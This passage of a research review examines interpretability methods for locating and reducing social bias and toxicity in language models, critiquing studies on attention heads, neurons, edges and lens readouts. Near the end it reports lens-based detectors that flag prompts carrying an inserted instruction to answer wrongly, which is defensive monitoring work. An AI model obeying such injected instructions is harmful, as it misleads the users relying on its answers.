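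Prakash and Lee then fine-tuned the models on sentences with swapped demographic terms, for example "men like shopping" in place of "women like shopping". This reduced the final score by an average of 3.15 points on StereoSet and 7.13 on CrowS-Pairs, although some categories got worse. The curves kept their shape and were often slightly lower. But the training changed attention weights in every layer, so a lower reading at layer 20 can result from a change in that layer or any earlier one.

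Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, reports a narrower location. Xia gave the models multiple-choice questions, each with a context that encouraged a stereotyped answer, and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between lens readings. This divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, peaked at layers 15–20 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 12–15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Xia concludes that the bias enters and becomes fixed in these layers.

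The peak doesn't establish that layers 15–20 cause the bias. Xia gives two definitions of the divergence, one comparing the two answer options and the other comparing prompts with and without the context. Under the second, any difference between the two prompts counts, even one unrelated to stereotypes. The divergence could also peak in the middle because later layers concentrate the probability on the answer letters, whatever the context. Attention may also be copying something that earlier layers computed at another position, as with "basketball" in the Michael Jordan example. Showing that layers 15–20 cause the bias would require ablating their modules.

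The stereotyped option was always "A" and the anti-stereotyped one "B", and Xia doesn't mention shuffling them, so a preference for the letter "A" would count as a stereotype. A fixed preference can't explain the whole result, because Llama chose "A" on 61.5% of the StereoSet questions with the context and on only 18.5% without it. But the context could also change how strongly the model favors a letter, so the curve may combine letter preference with social bias.

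Xia intervened at layer 16 of Llama by adding a vector computed from the average difference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped prompts. At all four strengths, 97% of the outputs were invalid. Xia attributes this to a conflict with the model's safety training. A simpler possibility is that the vector was too large. Adding a random vector of the same length would have tested this.

Xia's own methods correct the logits instead. The simpler one subtracts a multiple of the change that the context causes:

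corrected logits = logits with context − γ · (logits with context − logits without context)

With γ = 1, the result is the logits without the context, so the method removes the bias by ignoring the text that encouraged it. The more elaborate method weights the correction for each token by its similarity to the context's hidden states at the layer with the highest divergence. In Llama, this reduced stereotyped answers on StereoSet from 61.5% to 23.4%, while unrelated answers rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. The reductions were smaller on two other benchmarks, from 68.1% to 51.7% and from 72.4% to 55.6%. Xia didn't try the method with a different layer, so these results don't test whether the bias is located at the chosen one. The search for the layer also starts at layer 15, which excludes most of the range where Qwen's divergence peaked.

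#### When the reader supplies the stereotype

Another kind of readout, called Patchscopes, uses the model itself to describe a hidden state. A researcher takes a word's hidden state from one prompt and inserts it into a question about that word, in place of a placeholder. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, show that learned associations can distort the answer. For example, they inserted the hidden state of "broccoli" from a prompt that called it purple into a question asking whether its color was green or purple, and the model answered "green".

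One study compared nouns for which a model strongly favors one color with nouns for which it doesn't. Answers matched the source prompt less often for nouns with a strongly favored color, by 11.84% to 28.47% across four models. Each question appeared with the two colors in both orders, so a preference for the first option doesn't explain the difference.

The dataset also pairs occupations with "he" and "she", and the same error there could lead a researcher to locate bias in the wrong place. Suppose a hidden state comes from a sentence about a female engineer, and the model answers "he" when asked about that state. The researcher might conclude that the stereotype is in the hidden state, when it came from the layers that produce the answer.

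Gong, Yang and colleagues also looked for the best layer to take the hidden state from, using two measures together. The logit lens shows where the color in the source prompt scores higher than the usual color, and a gradient measure shows whether the inserted state affects the answer along the direction for that attribute. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.15, so a clear logit lens reading was a poor guide to the inserted state's effect on the answer.

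### Masking components and scaling attention

Some interventions inside the network have done less damage than Xia's. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues introduced UniBias, which masks MLP value vectors and attention heads that push a model toward particular labels in classification tasks. It selects components whose push is uneven between labels and nearly constant across prompts. The bias it targets is a token-level preference, like GPT-2's preference for "A", not a social stereotype. UniBias improved accuracy across 12 datasets and made the results less sensitive to prompt wording. The accuracy gain is better evidence than a lower bias score alone, because general damage can lower a bias score but is unlikely to raise accuracy on so many tasks. It still doesn't show that the masked components caused the preference, since removing any push toward an overused label could help.

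In 2025, Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran introduced ATLAS, a method for locating and reducing social bias. It uses prompts that ask the model to choose between people without giving a reason to prefer one, finds the layers where attention favors one of them, and scales that attention down. In models from GPT-2 XL to LLaMA 3, these layers were mostly in the last third of the network. Bias fell on three benchmarks, and perplexity rose by less than 1% on average. But reducing attention to the favored person makes the model less likely to name that person even if the stereotype comes from an earlier MLP, so the result is better evidence that intervening in these layers reduces bias than that the bias originates there.

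*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, also from 2025, gives a reason to look for bias in earlier layers. The researchers asked a model objective questions while assigning it different personas, and swapped activations between the prompts. Early MLPs turned the persona's words into richer representations, which attention in the middle layers then used to shape the answer. Some heads attended disproportionately to racial and color-based identities. This attention doesn't by itself make a head biased, because processing the sentence may require information from those words.

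### Zeroing neurons that respond to demographic words

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, selected MLP neurons by how much they respond to a change in one demographic word. They wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for that word, such as "old" or "young" before "neighbor". Each neuron's score is

BiasScore = average over pairs of | mean activation on prompt 1 − mean activation on prompt 2 |

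where each mean covers all positions in the prompt. They applied this to Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B, a model trained on a large amount of Spanish. For every model, language and demographic category, the average score was highest in the last layer.

They then zeroed between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about members of different groups. Some questions are ambiguous, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information. The others contain the information needed to answer. A positive bias score means the model chose stereotyped answers more often than anti-stereotyped ones. The table shows the scores, in percent, on questions about religion.

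| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons reduced bias on the ambiguous questions but increased it on the others, and zeroing 40 increased it on both. Martra and colleagues explain that BiasScore ignores the sign of the response, so it selects both neurons that push toward the stereotype and neurons that push against it.

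This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test randomly chosen neurons for comparison, so we can't tell whether the selected ones are special. Some of the changes are also small. BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so a fall from 5.33% to 3.67% means the lead of stereotyped over anti-stereotyped answers shrank from 32 answers to 22. The change in the 3B model is larger, but it comes from a single set of neurons.

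Most of the neurons BiasScore selects are in the last layer, where a neuron can affect the next token only through what it writes at the last position. But BiasScore averages the neuron's activation over the whole prompt and ignores the direction of its value vector. A neuron could respond strongly to "Muslim" several words earlier and contribute nothing to the model's answer.

One result fits this concern. Neuron 166 in layer 15 of Llama-3.2-1B scored 32% higher on religion than the next neuron, but zeroing it changed the overall bias score on ambiguous questions by only 0.12 points. Martra and colleagues conclude that the rest of the circuit compensates for its loss. However, layer 15 is the last of the model's 16 layers (counting from 0), so no later module could have compensated. The neuron may write very little toward either answer. Direct logit attribution would show whether this is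 so, because in the last layer a neuron's direct effect is its whole effect.

General ability fell only slightly. Llama-3.2-1B retained an average of 99.49% of its original performance on five benchmarks. This average covers experiments with 5 or 20 neurons, not 40. The researchers also didn't test general ability after zeroing the 20 religion neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, the intervention with the largest effect in the table. Retention can look high even after serious damage. The 1B model scores 32% on MMLU, so it would retain 78% of that score by guessing. Martra and colleagues take the result as confirmation that bias and general ability use separable circuits, but zeroing 20 random neurons out of 131,072 would probably do little harm too.

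### Connections that change with fine-tuning

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, looked for bias in the connections between modules rather than in the modules. Each connection, which they call an edge, carries one module's output to the input of a later one. They used 660 prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", along with versions that say "They" instead of "We". Their score was the probability of positive words among the model's top predictions, minus that of negative words. They ranked the edges by using a gradient to estimate how much this score would change if an edge carried the value it has when "abc" replaces the group's name in the prompt.

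The highest-ranked edges were mostly in the middle and late layers. In Llama-3 8B, they were spread over layers 14–23, with another group in layers 28–31. These layers overlap with the range Xia reports for a related model, but the two studies used different prompts and measures.

In direct tests, a few edges account for much less of the bias than gradient estimates suggest. The top 5% of edges accounted for at least 90% of the total estimated effect in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3 8B. But when Prama and colleagues replaced the values on those edges, the measured bias fell by only 5.7% in GPT-2 Small and 35.5% in Llama-3 8B. When they instead kept only the top 30 edges, the score for prompts with "We" differed from the full model's by 61% to 86% of the original value, depending on the model.

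They then fine-tuned the models and repeated the search. After training on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the prompts, 92% of the top 300 edges for "We" prompts remained in GPT-2 Small, but only 2% remained in Llama-2 7B. After training designed to reduce the bias, 98% remained in GPT-2 Small and none in Llama-3 8B. But when they ranked edges using both kinds of prompts together, 84% of the top edges in Llama-3 8B remained after the same bias-reducing training.

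If these figures are right, a list of biased edges can become outdated after a model update that has nothing to do with bias. Some of the change could be noise in the ranking. Randomly chosen sets of edges would overlap by less than 1%, so the rankings aren't arbitrary, but that doesn't show how repeatable they are. A better comparison would search the unchanged model twice, using a different half of the prompts each time.

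The interventions included a random control, which *Fairness Pruning* lacked. The table shows the results when Prama and colleagues replaced the values on 1% of the edges. HellaSwag tests how well a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Model and edges | Bias | HellaSwag | Increase in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, top-ranked | −3.2% | −7.0% | 440 |
| GPT-2 Small, random | −1.6% | −5.5% | 1,576,099 |
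| Llama-3 8B, top-ranked | −35.6% | −54.0% | 101,349 |
| Llama-3 8B, random | −9.9% | −50.4% | 303,301 |

Intervening on the top-ranked edges reduced the bias more than intervening on random ones, and in these two models it raised perplexity less, so the ranking contains some information about the bias. But Llama-3 8B was so badly damaged that its lower bias score means little. A model that gave all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would have a per-token perplexity of 128,256, so the damaged model is not far from guessing at random. Prama and colleagues also say that the reduction doesn't count as selective debiasing, and they conclude that the bias shares pathways with general language processing. The damage from intervening on random edges, though, suggests that the intervention itself is also too harsh.

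### Toxicity in models of 8 and 70 billion parameters

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) compared where toxicity is visible in a model with where an intervention works best. The same method could apply to social bias. Their tool, OmniLens, is a version of the tuned lens with far fewer parameters, which made it practical to train lenses for six points in every layer, including the inputs and outputs of attention sublayers and MLPs. They trained 482 lenses for LLaMA-3.3-70B.

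To find toxic heads, the researchers ran the model on 200 toxic prompts and used a lens to project each head's output at the last position onto the vocabulary. They counted how many of the top 50 tokens were on a list of toxic words. In the 8B model, the top five heads accounted for about 35% of the toxic words counted. The researchers then zeroed the 15 highest-ranked heads, had the model continue toxic prompts, and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier.

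An appendix repeats the experiment with heads chosen by other lenses and with random heads. The figures are for the 8B model.

| How the heads were chosen | Share of toxic words in the top five heads | Change in toxicity after zeroing 15 heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OmniLens, recommended training | 35% | −16.7% |
| OmniLens, lower-memory training | 20% | +0.4% |
| Full-size tuned lens | 19% | −0.8% |
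| Logit lens | 16% | −7.3% |
| At random | – | +5.2% |

All four lenses ranked the same head first, head 24 of layer 23, and the recommended version shared three of its top five heads with each of the others. Yet only zeroing the heads it selected clearly reduced toxicity. The logit lens did better than two of the trained lenses. The tuned lens was at a disadvantage because Pettyjohn and colleagues had trained it on the residual stream rather than on attention outputs. Perplexity hardly changed in any of these cases, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the reduction. But each result comes from a single run on 100 prompts, and the researchers treat differences of a few points as noise. Zeroing one particular set of heads helped in this experiment, but that doesn't show that heads with a toxic readout are good targets in general.

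The order reversed when the researchers used a gentler intervention than zeroing heads. They subtracted a direction associated with toxic words from the attention output of every layer that contained a selected head. Selecting heads with the lower-memory lens now reduced toxicity most, by 27.8%, compared with 17.6% for the recommended lens. Perplexity rose from 9.66 to 12.7 with the lower-memory lens and to 11.8 with the recommended one. This intervention changes whole attention sublayers, so it can't show whether the selected heads were the right ones.

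#### The 70B model

In the 70B model, the top five heads accounted for only about 10% of the toxic words. Zeroing the 15 highest-ranked heads reduced toxicity by 4.1%, while zeroing 15 random ones reduced it by 0.5%. Because the test used only 40 prompts, Pettyjohn and colleagues treat these two results as no different. They suggest that zeroing heads works only when the signal is concentrated in a few of them.

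The two experiments also differ in how much of the model they remove. Fifteen heads are about 1.5% of the 1,024 heads in the 8B model but 0.3% of the 5,120 in the 70B model. Zeroing 75 heads in the larger model would be a fairer comparison, and would show whether toxicity didn't fall because the heads were poor targets or because too few were removed. Later modules might also compensate, as in the self-repair experiments. The researchers describe their explanation as observational.

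#### Visible toxicity and effective interventions

In the 8B model, the researchers also ranked the six types of measuring point by how much toxicity the lenses detected there and, separately, by how much toxicity fell when they subtracted the toxic direction there. They chose the strength of the subtraction so that perplexity rose by no more than 10%. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.43. The lenses detected the least toxicity in MLP outputs, but subtracting the direction there reduced the model's toxicity the most, by 34%. Subtracting it from MLP inputs, where the lenses detected a lot of toxicity, made the model more toxic.

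The correlation is weak evidence of an inverse relationship, because two unrelated rankings of six items would have a correlation at least this far from zero about 40% of the time. The individual results are more informative because they show that the place where bias is most visible can be a bad target, even if visibility and effectiveness aren't generally opposed.

This could happen because an MLP's input reflects everything that earlier modules have added to the residual stream, while its output contains only what that MLP adds. The interventions also differ, since changing an MLP's output directly changes the residual stream, while changing only its input affects the stream through what the MLP computes from it. A trained lens can also show toxic words that later modules have not yet produced.

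The best target also varied between models. In GPT-2, intervening on the input to attention worked best, reducing toxicity 2.2 times as much as the original method for attention heads. In the 8B model, intervening there had almost no effect.

### Whether a location predicts where an edit will work

Researchers had already found a similar mismatch for factual knowledge. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared two ways of choosing which layer to edit. One was causal tracing, which adds noise to the prompt and then restores hidden states, much like the earlier experiments on GPT-2 XL. The other was to edit the MLP weights in each layer and measure how well the model learned a replacement fact. The layers that causal tracing identified were not the best ones to edit, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing gave no sign that the model stored the fact.

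Hase and colleagues also tested other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and amplifying it. In one variant, tracing results were somewhat related to the edit's success, but even there, the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

Causal tracing may still have found the right locations. Restoring a hidden state tests whether it carries information the model needs, while an edit adds a new influence on the output and can work anywhere with a path to the answer. The changes to GPT-2's value vectors in *Anchored Answers* are an extreme case, since adding a push toward the right letter can work even in a neuron that never favored "A". An edit at the true source of a bias can also fail if it's too weak, damages the model or leads other parts of it to take over. Studies therefore need to test separately whether an edit works and whether the location is right.

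A readout can still be useful for monitoring without identifying a cause. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained detectors on layer-by-layer lens readings from normal multiple-choice prompts, then tested whether they could recognize prompts with an inserted instruction to give a wrong answer. On five tasks, the detectors ranked an attacked prompt above a normal one 99.7% of the time. The plain logit lens did about as well. Detection was weaker on questions that required factual knowledge, at 80% on one such task and 67% on another for the 70B model. A monitor like this needs only a reliable difference between the two kinds of prompt, whether or not the layer that shows the difference also causes the wrong answer.

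Readouts can also reduce the number of places to test. In another experiment, Pettyjohn and colleagues used questions that require an intermediate step, such as asking for the capital of the country that makes champagne. They computed the difference between the hidden states for such a question and for one that names France directly, then added it to the residual stream at a layer chosen with the help of the lens. At four times the normal strength, this layer gave 61% of the largest possible gain in the 8B model and 82% in the 70B model, compared with 34% and 66% for the last layer. The lens offered no advantage at normal strength, where the last layer was best.

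A similar search for social bias would use the readout to choose candidates among both the inputs and outputs of modules, not only where the stereotype is most visible. In the toxicity study, the researchers scored 192 points in the 8B model but ran only 24 series of interventions, on the highest-ranked points of each type. The scoring and interventions together took less than ten minutes on one machine. If the researchers had kept only the type with the strongest readout, they would have missed the MLP outputs, where the intervention worked best.
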